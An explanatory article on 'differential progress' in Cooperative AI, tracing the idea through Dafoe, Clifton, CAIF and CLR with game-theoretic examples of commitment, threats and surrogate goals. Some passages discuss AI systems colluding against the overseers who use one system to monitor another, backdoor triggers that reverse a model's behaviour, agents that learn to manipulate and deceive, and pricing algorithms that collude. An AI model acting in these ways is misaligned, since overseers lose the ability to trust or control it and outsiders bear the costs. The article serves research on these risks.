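# Differential progress on cooperative AI capabilities as a research priority

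## What the proposal says and where it came from

Differential progress on cooperative AI capabilities means advancing the skills that help AI systems cooperate, with people and with one another, faster than the skills that help them threaten, deceive or exploit. Its supporters want AI research to make this a priority. This is difficult because the two sets of skills overlap. An AI system that models other agents well can find agreements that suit them, but it can also deceive them more effectively. A system that can commit itself to keeping a promise can use the same means to commit itself to carrying out a threat. Research that makes AI systems better at dealing with others in general may therefore also make them more dangerous.

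The proposal belongs to Cooperative AI, a field whose researchers try to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set this scope. The idea of differential progress developed between January 2020 and March 2022, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a research funder, adopted it as an aim.

### The basic terms

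As Dafoe and colleagues use the term, cooperation means that agents seek ways to improve their welfare jointly. The agents may be people, machines, firms or states. Coercion means getting something from another agent through threats or force. Cooperation benefits at least those who take part, which coercion does not guarantee, but it can harm outsiders. Firms that agree to keep prices high, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. This is collusion, meaning cooperation among some agents that harms others or defeats useful competition.

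The proposal mostly concerns mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, can both gain from a deal but also have reasons to lie to each other. Partners in a card game have no reason to lie to each other, and chess opponents have nothing to gain from a deal. Mixed-motive settings are common. If two players each choose between two options, and each ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. But Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

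The Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance on research it may fund draws a further distinction between a system's capability, what it can do, and its propensity, what it tends to do. For example, a negotiating agent may be able to bluff but rarely do so.

### Four groups of capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide the capabilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate each with self-driving cars. Understanding covers other agents' beliefs, goals and abilities. For example, a car nearing a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has to work out whether the pedestrian has noticed it. Communication includes reading a police officer's wave as permission to enter an intersection. Commitment matters when a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, because another driver will make room only if the car commits to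 moving along instead of staying in the gap. Institutions, such as a well-designed congestion charge, shape the behaviour of a whole population of drivers.

Each group of capabilities can also be used for harm. Understanding a target reveals its weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages others believe can use that skill to lie. Insights into how to design institutions may help someone promote obedience or redirect an institution to benefit a few people.

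*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) includes games that can illustrate the double use of commitment. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up losing 2. If each could bind itself to cooperate on condition that the other did the same, both would lose only 1.

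In his threat game, a target who gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a binding commitment, the threatener has no reason to accept that loss once the target has refused. A target who sees this will refuse, so the threat is not worth making. If the threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat, the target must choose between losing 5 and losing 10. But if the target has meanwhile bound itself to refuse, the threatener carries out the threat and they lose 12 in total. So the ability to make binding commitments, which helps the players in the first game, makes extortion worthwhile in the second and can leave both players worse off. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can advance the helpful use of this ability without also advancing the harmful one.

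### Differential technology development

The proposal applies a more general idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, illustrates this with fast cars and seat belts. Both were going to exist eventually, but the number of road deaths depended in part on how long fast cars were in use before seat belts were.

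The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) under the name "differential technological development". Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, credits him with the term, though not with the concept. Bostrom considered bans weak because many independent powers will be able to develop any technology with large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could influence the rate of development and perhaps the sequence, so he recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons. He regarded advances that help offence and defence equally as generally neutral for security, except when responsible countries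 make them.

Other writers then extended the idea beyond technology. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, Muehlhauser and Salamon used the term "differential intellectual progress" to include work such as solving problems in decision theory before advanced AI arrives. Convergence Analysis proposed "differential progress" as the broadest term, for prioritizing any kind of risk-reducing development over risk-increasing ones. It also tentatively suggested that advancing good developments is often better than obstructing bad ones, because people resist attempts to cut funding or restrict knowledge. This advice suits research funders, since they have little power to stop other people's work.

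Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argued in *Differential technology development* that acting on the idea requires the ability to anticipate what a technology will do and the ability to change its timing relative to other technologies. They concluded that both are sometimes viable, and kept that conclusion in the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). This is a modest finding, and anticipation is the harder requirement for risks that have not yet appeared. As the Cooperative AI Foundation concedes in its course, few people could have predicted the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents.

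This is a case of what scholars of technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) summarises it, nobody can foresee all the risks of a technology early on, and changing the technology once it is entrenched is very difficult or impossible. Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, and favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in. Dafoe and colleagues, though, argue that earlier work on cooperation is better, all else equal, because cooperation depends on established vocabularies, norms and protocols, and society could lock in poor ones as it deploys more AI systems. Researchers who wait to learn which capabilities are dangerous may therefore start after these conventions are established.

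### From a worry to a funder's aim

Clifton published his agenda in January 2020 at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with large-scale suffering. It is about how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among actors equipped with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In a short section (2.5), Clifton considers two ways that better technical understanding from this research could do harm. Insights about credible commitment could make threats more effective and more likely. Naive use of idealised models of rationality could also do more harm than good, as some critics believe it did in Cold War strategy.

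Elsewhere in the agenda, Clifton describes how the first of these could happen. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might likewise rush to commit to threats before their rivals do. Clifton concludes that the dangers of progress in this area deserve research of their own, but he does not propose sorting capabilities into those worth advancing and those worth leaving alone.

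In section 5.4 of their December 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can identify capabilities "disproportionately useful for (pareto-improving) cooperation, as opposed to coercion". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. They suggest a few candidates, and also ask whether researchers can separate gains in cooperative skill from gains in coercive skill and give AI systems the cooperative gains first.

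These are questions, and the 2020 paper does not set a priority. The paper's working assumption, if fully accepted, would reduce the need to choose capabilities carefully. This "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" holds that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to raise welfare overall. Dafoe and colleagues reason that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. They add that when everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard gain little advantage over each other. Dafoe and colleagues were not fully convinced, and noted that the strength of the argument depends on the social context and on the kind of competence that increases.

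Dafoe and five co-authors then announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. It started with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, that nonprofit is now Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF's mission was to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. Cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners.

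On 10 March 2022, Clifton and Sammy Martin, a PhD student also affiliated with CLR, gave a seminar in CAIF's series. In the abstract, published in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they turned the earlier question into a recommendation, arguing that CAIF could achieve its mission only by focusing on skills that robustly improve social welfare instead of skills that are "dangerously dual-use". They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They said that knowing whether such progress was happening would require a rigorous definition and a way to measure it, and described their work on both as early-stage.

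CAIF then added the idea to its mission description and referred readers to the seminar. This was not an independent endorsement. Clifton wrote the CLR agenda, gave the seminar, and now sits on CAIF's board and works as a grantmaker for its original funder. Dafoe, who was lead author on the 2020 paper, is also a trustee and co-wrote the work on differential technology development with Sandbrink.

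### CAIF's definition, phrase by phrase

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wants to support research that makes significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones, according to its *Mission*. Cooperative capabilities are those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. Dual-use capabilities are useful for things like deception, manipulation or disempowering other agents, so they may not improve welfare robustly.

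"Significant progress" requires cooperative capabilities to advance in absolute terms. A funder could improve the balance just by holding back dual-use work, but that would not meet this requirement. CAIF looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support, so a project that a large company would finish anyway counts for little, even if it advances cooperative capabilities.

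"Social welfare" depends on whose welfare counts. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish an individual perspective, from which a researcher tries to help one agent achieve its goals among other agents, from a planner's perspective, which considers the welfare of a whole population. An AI assistant that negotiates a lower rent for its user has done well from the individual perspective, but a planner would also count the effects on the landlord and perhaps the other tenants. CAIF speaks of "the benefit of all" and accepts that some advances in Cooperative AI may not benefit everyone, but it does not say how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

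The phrase "a wide range of environments" comes with no list of environments and no weights for them. Suppose a bargaining skill raises welfare a little in nine settings out of ten and leads to disaster in the tenth. It would meet the standard if every setting counted equally, but not if settings were weighted by what is at stake. The result also depends on who else has the skill, since the hypothesis in the 2020 paper concerns widely shared competence. Propensity matters too, because a capability affects welfare only when a system uses it, and the same skill would have a different effect in a system inclined to exploit others.

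The phrase "relative to" does not specify how to measure the comparison. If cooperative capability rose from 20 to 30 on a hypothetical scale while dual-use capability rose from 10 to 16, the gap would widen from 10 to 14, which looks like differential progress, but the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.875, which looks like the opposite. The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the research. *Cooperative AI*, a post about points that confuse beginners in the field, argues that developers outside the field are already building the dangerous capabilities, and that the field should study these as they emerge and try to steer them. On that view, a project could be worthwhile even if it made dual-use skills somewhat stronger, provided those skills were coming anyway and the cooperative gains were not.

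The two categories also overlap. The ability to understand other agents may well raise welfare in many environments, but it is useful for deception too, so it fits both. The definition can help researchers choose what to work on only if they divide such broad abilities into narrower ones that belong more clearly to one category.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) says that more research is needed to fully define the skills behind cooperative intelligence, and it teaches in its course that there is no clear answer yet to what differential development would look like in Cooperative AI. In practice, according to the course, people in the field consider the risks each time they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. Because publication is often irreversible, CAIF advises them to err on the side of caution and consult safety-minded colleagues first.

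## Judging whether a capability favours cooperation or coercion

Broad abilities such as modelling others or making commitments serve both cooperation and coercion, so a researcher or funder has to judge one form of an ability in one kind of setting. Dafoe and colleagues suggested several forms that may favour cooperation, including messages that the receiver can ignore and contracts that need every party's consent, but they gave at most a line or two of argument for each. None of their suggestions concerns modelling other agents, which is probably the hardest ability to divide into cooperative and coercive forms.

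### Modelling other agents

Accurate knowledge of an opponent can prevent a war. Clifton gives the example of two countries disputing a territory they cannot divide. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, a war would do each one damage worth 2, and the stronger country would win 60% of the time. If they fight, the stronger country can expect 4 (60% of 10, less 2) and the weaker country 2. If they agree on the odds, they can instead hold a lottery that gives the stronger country a 60% chance of getting the territory. The lottery is worth 6 to the stronger country and 4 to the weaker one, so each gains 2 by avoiding the damage of war.

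But a stronger country that knows how badly its neighbour would do in a war can also threaten to fight unless the draw gives it odds of almost 80%. The weaker country would still do slightly better by accepting than by fighting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course treats theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, as dual-use because it helps with manipulation and deception as well as cooperation. It also raises the possibility of further risks if language models could follow longer chains of beliefs about beliefs (what A thinks B thinks A wants) than the people they deal with.

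Better modelling can even undermine cooperation between agents who mean no harm. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, each has reason to defect in the last round, because the other cannot retaliate afterwards. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails if the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge does not extend far enough, in which case they may go on cooperating.

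Restricting what an agent does with its knowledge may be easier than making the skill itself safe. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe described one way to do this. Two parties put their AI delegates in a sealed environment, and only a proposed deal, or the news that there is none, comes out. Negotiators often hold back information because the other side could use it against them later, and the seal removes that danger. One delegate could still outwit the other inside the sealed environment.

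### Communication

An agent that can make itself understood and believed can reach agreements that a less articulate agent would miss, but it can also lie more effectively. Dafoe and colleagues think that skill at cheap talk (messages that are free to send and bind nobody) plausibly favours cooperation, because receivers can stop listening if it harms them. A sender who lies too often loses its audience, so the skill should benefit senders only where receivers also benefit.

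This argument assumes that receivers notice when they are losing. A careful liar can send mostly true messages and lie only when it matters, so that listening still benefits the receiver on average, though less than listening to an honest sender would. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by CAIF, mentions an experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared channel. Cheap talk can also carry threats, such as a kidnapper's phone call, which costs almost nothing to make but which the family cannot safely ignore.

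Dafoe and colleagues also list trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that verifies observations, and norms against lying. A mediator hears each side's private information and proposes a settlement, ideally under rules that make honesty the best strategy for both. The parties would have to trust the mediator, and an AI mediator could have a hidden flaw. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe warned that a developer can give an AI system a trigger that reverses its behaviour, which could be very hard to detect even for someone who can inspect the system's internals.

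Hardware that verifies claims makes true claims easier to prove and false ones harder to prove. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could settle who caused an accident. This favours honesty, but an honest message can still be a threat. Clifton notes that in the game of Chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it happen. Hardware that proves a weapon will fire automatically would make the owner's threat more effective.

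Reputation has a similar weakness. Hammond and colleagues accept that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats, but argue that this may often fail because the agent loses something each time it carries out a threat and must also escape punishment. In Clifton's threat game, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat and gains 5 when a target gives in. A threatener who meets many targets could make up the loss from carrying out one threat with the gain from the next target who gives in. Whether a reputation system favours cooperation depends largely on whether anyone punishes the threatener.

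### Commitment

Commitment is easier to divide into cooperative and coercive forms, because its effects depend on who has to agree and on what conditions. The table shows the likely result of four arrangements in Clifton's Prisoner's Dilemma and threat game, for cases where the players see any commitment before they act and the target has made none of its own.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma (both players) | Threat game (target, threatener) |
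|---|---|---|
| No commitment | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| One player can commit, but only unconditionally | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| One player can commit conditionally | −1, −1 | −5, 5 |
| A contract that both must sign | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

An unconditional promise to cooperate does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other player would defect and lose nothing, while the player who made the promise would lose 3. If one player instead promises to cooperate only if the other does, the other loses 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, and so cooperates. Both players end up 1 better off than if they had both defected, and only one of them needs the ability to commit.

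An extortionist needs the same conditional form of commitment. Threatening to harm the target only if it refuses makes paying the better choice, but the target has no reason to pay if the harm will come either way.

Dafoe and colleagues ask whether multilateral mechanisms, such as legal contracts, favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. Contracts do in these two games, because both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would sign one to cooperate, but the target of a threat has no reason to sign one that exposes it to a loss of 5.

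The protection covers only people who must sign the contract. Suppose the threatener signs a contract with an accomplice, promising to pay the accomplice 3 if it fails to carry out the threat. The threatener would now lose 3 by backing down and only 2 by carrying out the threat, so the threat is credible although the target signed nothing. But once the target has refused, both signatories would do better if the threatener paid the accomplice 1 to cancel the contract. A target who expects them to do this can still refuse. Such contracts are therefore most dangerous when the signatories cannot cancel them or settle privately, which may be true of some automated contracts.

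The law already makes some distinctions of this kind. Clifton notes that courts enforce agreements, but laws typically don't let a threatener ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. Designers of commitment systems for AI agents could copy this restriction. Banning all unilateral commitments would go too far, because potential victims use them too. In Clifton's game, a threatener that must follow through gains on average only if the target gives in more than two times in seven, so a target with a believable policy of refusal is not worth threatening.

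The ability to commit also creates a reason to commit first, which can lead to what Clifton calls a "commitment race". In his version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, the driver who swerves loses 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. Drivers who race to rule out swerving therefore risk a large loss for a small advantage. Transparency might help, since a country that monitors its rival can detect an attempt to build a doomsday device, but transparency also makes commitments more effective.

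States have already automated some commitments. Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. It was supposed to deter an attack, but people would have had little chance to stop it once it was triggered. Clifton sketches a less rigid alternative, in which each side commits to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular division of the prize. This avoids disaster if both sides have the same division in mind, but can fail if they calculate a fair division differently.

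### Punishment

Cooperation often depends on the ability to punish, even though punishment looks like a coercive skill. Contracts work partly because the parties accept a penalty for breaking them, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's course teaches that social norms cannot function among agents that cannot punish one another. The course also lists opponent shaping, or influencing how another agent learns, as a dual-use skill.

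A punishment's purpose is often unclear from the behaviour alone. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair offers, even though this costs them money. Clifton treats such a rejection as equivalent to carrying out the threat in the threat game. Most people would call the rejection standing up for fairness, but an extortionist who punishes a victim for not paying also accepts a loss to hurt someone who refused a demand.

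The content of the demand and the size of the penalty are better guides. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, a fine slightly above 1 makes cooperation the better choice. A fine of 10 would deter no more defections between players who understand the rules, and would do more damage if imposed by mistake. Hammond and colleagues similarly consider vengefulness a crude way to sustain cooperation compared with carefully calibrated punishment. A project that teaches agents to punish proportionately, under rules they would accept for themselves, is more likely to favour cooperation than one that makes them better at punishing in general. Even so, an agent that has learned to calculate the smallest effective penalty could use that skill for extortion.

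### Can the two kinds of skill be separated?

Most of the published doubts come from people who support research on Cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches that essentially all capabilities that give an agent influence over others are dual-use, and that they would make a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers did not intend) much more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues say they look for research that advances the beneficial uses of commitment, but that it will not generally be possible to isolate these uses completely.

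The examples above suggest that this is truer of agents' skills than of the arrangements around them. A contract system can require consent, and a sealed environment can limit what leaves it. But an agent that has learned to negotiate well under these safeguards can still negotiate well without them.

Training may also produce cooperative and coercive skills together. Dafoe and colleagues regard competition between groups as one of the greatest drivers of cooperative ability, because a group whose members work well together can defeat its rivals, and the rivals then improve. They concede that agents trained through such competition may also learn to compete and coerce. Hammond and colleagues add that competition could select for traits such as vengefulness and deceptiveness, especially when developers choose agents for outperforming others rather than for performing well in absolute terms.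 Rewarding absolute performance might help, but they list its effect as an open question.

#### Collusion and exclusion

Even if researchers could remove every coercive use, cooperation could still do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course states that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. The difference lies in the effect on outsiders, who have no opportunity to refuse. Requiring all parties to consent protects the people who sign a price-fixing agreement but not their customers.

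Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm may learn that collusion is profitable.

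Some proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to monitor another, which fails if the two collude against their overseers. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this risk is probably one of the biggest downsides of the Cooperative AI programme from a safety perspective.

Andrew Critch was more sceptical of multi-agent reinforcement learning, one of the field's main methods, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored areas of research on how much they would help humanity survive advanced AI. He gave this one 2 out of 10, though he called the scores entirely subjective. He thought that its main use would be to deploy fleets of interacting machines, and that even work on cooperation between them could help machines cooperate to the exclusion of people.

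#### The case for broad competence

The main reply to these doubts is the hypothesis that broad cooperative competence is beneficial. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the hypothesis is "probably true" and that testing it should be at the top of the field's agenda.

The case for prioritising cooperative capabilities rests partly on the point that harm to outsiders is only a secondary effect of cooperation, but secondary effects can be larger than direct ones. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the example of factory farming, where people's improved ability to work together has arguably caused more suffering to animals than benefit to people. Dafoe agreed that this was a good example of exclusion, and possibly a warning for humans if AI systems come to cooperate much better with one another than with people. He also compared cooperation to trade, which can leave some people without their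 former partners but eventually benefits almost everyone. That comparison is reassuring only for those who still have something to offer in exchange, so it does not extend to farm animals.

The hypothesis also depends on gains in coercive skill largely cancelling out. Dafoe and colleagues add that, by contrast, each agent benefits when others become better at cooperating. Coercive gains cancel out only if both sides improve by similar amounts. If only the stronger side gains a new means of making threats, nothing offsets it. Dafoe and colleagues consider the argument strongest where coercion only moves wealth between agents. Their argument about destructive abilities relies on deterrence, and they point out that the world has not become more destructive since the invention of nuclear weapons.

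Even equals can both lose in the threat game if each has bound itself not to back down. Deterrence prevents this only if each side learns of the other's commitment in time. The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that AI systems making many fast decisions would reliably deter each other.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue from history that large cooperative structures tend to be more effective than small parasitic ones, since evolution produced multicellular organisms from single cells and human societies grew from tribes into cities and states. But in the same 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, when many of these larger societies formed. The historical record is therefore stronger evidence that cooperation spreads than that it soon makes most people better off.

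#### What would happen anyway

If other developers are already building the dangerous capabilities, research on cooperation is less likely to create new dangers, but by the same reasoning it is also less likely to create new benefits. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that almost any effort to develop AI should produce some cooperative skill, because the skill is useful, and he argued for extra work on the grounds that it would bring more of that skill sooner. He said that Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who both write about advanced AI, think cooperative ability matters greatly but will arrive as a by-product. If they are right, cooperative and coercive skills will both improve without any given project, so a project is worth funding only if it changes the balance between them.

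Others would prefer AI systems to acquire social skills late. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold this view. As he described it, an AI system that was superhuman at materials science but socially naive could bring large economic and medical benefits while remaining easier for people to manage. This position is stronger the harder it is to separate cooperative skills from coercive ones, because any advance in cooperation would then also make AI systems better at outwitting people. Dafoe answers that rapid technological progress will cause disruption that societies may be unable to handle unless they become better at cooperating first.

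## Choosing projects under this priority

CAIF and CLR have both had to use differential progress to choose particular projects. CAIF funds other people's research, so it applies this priority mainly through the criteria it sets for applicants. CLR is a small research group that mostly chooses its own work, and since 2020 much of that work has been about conflict between AI systems.

### How CAIF selects research

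The Cooperative AI Foundation assesses projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability. An important project is likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all. A result that specialists would admire can fail this test if it does not help anyone build more cooperative systems. Work that would happen anyway, such as work on a problem that several groups are already racing to solve, rates lower on neglectedness. A tractable project is in a research area that lends itself to progress.

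A dual-use project could pass all three tests. Suppose a team wants to train language models to negotiate for their users. The models might reach more deals but might also get better at bluffing. The Cooperative AI Foundation would probably turn this project down because companies have good reason to pay for it. The foundation's *Research Grants 2025* says that it is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results. But if the skill had no commercial value, neglectedness would count in the project's favour however dangerous the skill was.

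The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore needs a separate check on harm. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open to applicants until 20 December 2026, requires them to consider whether their research might contribute to more dangerous systems and whether they can mitigate that risk. This requirement is weaker than differential progress because applicants don't have to compare the cooperative gains with the dual-use ones.

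CAIF believes the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, so it gives low priority to funding work on settings where all agents share a goal. It generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person. It also prefers research whose results could apply to future systems over research that depends heavily on the quirks of current models.

These restrictions became more specific in 2025 because the previous year's broad call had gone badly. A large majority of the 2024 proposals were out of scope, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. CAIF funded three, for about £660,000 in total. Even with two more awaiting revision, this was less than half its budget. CAIF then published a list of research areas and required applicants to choose at least one. It gave high priority to two of them,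 which cover the capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation.

The capabilities area comes closest to the idea of differential progress. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) invites researchers to define these capabilities, argue rigorously about whether AI systems should have them, and measure them in frontier systems. CAIF is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable capabilities, or desirable uses of them, from undesirable ones. It also invites work on how far its aim of differentially developing beneficial capabilities is achievable. Applicants might assess, for example, whether a given capability helps or harms cooperation overall or only in certain settings.

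The propensities area covers tendencies such as spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* warns applicants not to confuse cooperativeness with pure altruism. Others can exploit an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so few developers would deploy it. The foundation wants propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some other agents are exploiters. It also wants to know whether these propensities survive further training.

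### The joint call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 CAIF announced a much larger funding call with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic science funder Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The call offers up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per project, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Until 2025, CAIF's own grants had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000.

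The call has four priority areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of agent networks, including how they fail or become volatile
- the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use when they deal with one another
- methods for overseeing and controlling large populations of agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a programme of multi-agent safety, which is research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Reviewers consider whether a project would improve people's ability to understand, evaluate or control these risks, and whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which is close to CAIF's test of neglectedness. The programme's rationale and eight selection criteria do not use the terms "differential progress" or "dual-use".

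A project could meet these criteria and still fail to favour cooperation. One inspiration for the call was an ARIA programme that favours infrastructure that lets agents make contracts securely, at scale and without intermediaries. Such contracts would help agents keep their agreements, but if nobody can cancel them, they could also back threats against outsiders. A researcher who accepts the priority would have to add a safeguard that the criteria do not require, such as a rule against contracts that reward harming people who have not signed them.

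The funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed none on its blog by 9 September. The foundation is revising its research priorities in 2027, so the 2025 areas may change for future applicants.

### When work on conflict adds something to alignment

Clifton's 2020 agenda included research on "peaceful bargaining strategies", which avoid destructive conflict and which rational agents prefer to strategies that lead to it. One example is holding a lottery for disputed territory instead of fighting a war over it.

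By 2021 CLR researchers were testing whether AI agents could learn to reach agreements of this kind. One algorithm that produced cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often failed in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Agents from separate training runs, which stood in for agents from different developers, often reached an outcome that was worse for both than another available one. This suggests that one fairly safe-looking project under the priority is to have developers agree in advance on the standard of fairness their agents will use. That would help the agents reach deals without making them much better at threatening one another.

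CLR also began to study how AI systems might come to value harming others for its own sake. Research on evolution offers several explanations for spite in humans. A readiness to harm others can deter bad behaviour, signal resolve in a dispute, or give an individual an advantage over rivals. Some training methods might create similar pressures.

But this research may be unnecessary if ordinary work on AI alignment would prevent the same conflicts. Clifton, Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni addressed this question in three posts in October 2022, the last of which was the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* They use "intent alignment" to mean that AI systems try to do what their overseers want, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean highly capable AI systems.

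One argument is that technical work on conflict makes a difference only if AI systems would otherwise fight at least some of the time, despite the harm to people. The systems might fight because they do not see the conflict as bad, for example because they are spiteful. They might also want to avoid a conflict but be unable to, perhaps because neither side can prove that it will keep a peace agreement.

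This work must also help prevent conflicts that alignment alone would not. Aligned systems might still enter conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection. For this to happen, a system would have to lack some cooperative skill or misunderstand what its overseers want, and consulting them would have to fail, perhaps because a catastrophe had left them unable to respond or because the system had unintentionally corrupted their preferences. Alternatively, alignment might fail, but researchers could still make the resulting systems less prone to conflict.

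The authors favoured two directions of research. One is to help aligned systems avoid locking in disastrous bargaining decisions, partly by writing a manual for their overseers. The other is to find out how conflict-seeking preferences arise, since developers might be able to prevent these even in an otherwise misaligned system. For example, if developers stop rewarding systems for outscoring each other, the systems no longer gain by lowering each other's scores. This removes a pressure towards spite without requiring developers to predict exactly what goals the systems will acquire.

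Meeting these conditions shows only that a project could reduce conflict. The posts note that better cooperation between AI systems could also help them collude against people, but don't examine that danger. A funder still has to weigh a project's cooperative benefits against the harm it could do.

### A worked example: surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent really values. It could be as trivial as keeping anyone from pressing a harmless button. Researchers at CLR developed the idea to limit the damage from threats, and it is one of the clearest candidates for a technique that favours cooperation.

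Clifton adds a surrogate goal to the threat game. The target acts through a representative, such as an AI agent, which treats a press of the button as a loss of 10, though the target itself loses nothing. The table gives the real payoffs, with the target's first.

| What the threatener threatens | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The true goal | −5, 5 | −10, −2 |
| The surrogate goal | −5, 5 | 0, −1.9 |

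The threatener gains 5 from either threat if the target gives in. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat against the true goal but only 1.9 by carrying out one against the surrogate. So the threatener does at least as well by threatening the surrogate, provided the target is equally likely to give in to either threat. If the target gives in half the time, the threatener's average gain rises from 1.5 to 1.55, while the target's average loss falls from 7.5 to 2.5.

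The target must therefore commit itself to treating threats against the surrogate exactly as it would those against its true goal. This commitment is difficult to make believable, because the target has an obvious reason to refuse every demand once it has nothing real to lose. With these payoffs, if the target gave in to surrogate threats even slightly less often, such as 49% of the time instead of 50%, the threatener would do better to threaten the true goal again.

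In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests compensating the threatener for this uncertainty by reducing its loss from attacking the surrogate. If that loss were 1 instead of 1.9, the threatener would still prefer the surrogate as long as the target gave in at least about 42% of the time. But a larger reduction also encourages threats. With a loss of 1, they are profitable against any target that gives in more than one time in six, instead of two times in seven.

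Surrogate goals do not prevent extortion either. A target that gives in still loses 5. They help only when the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

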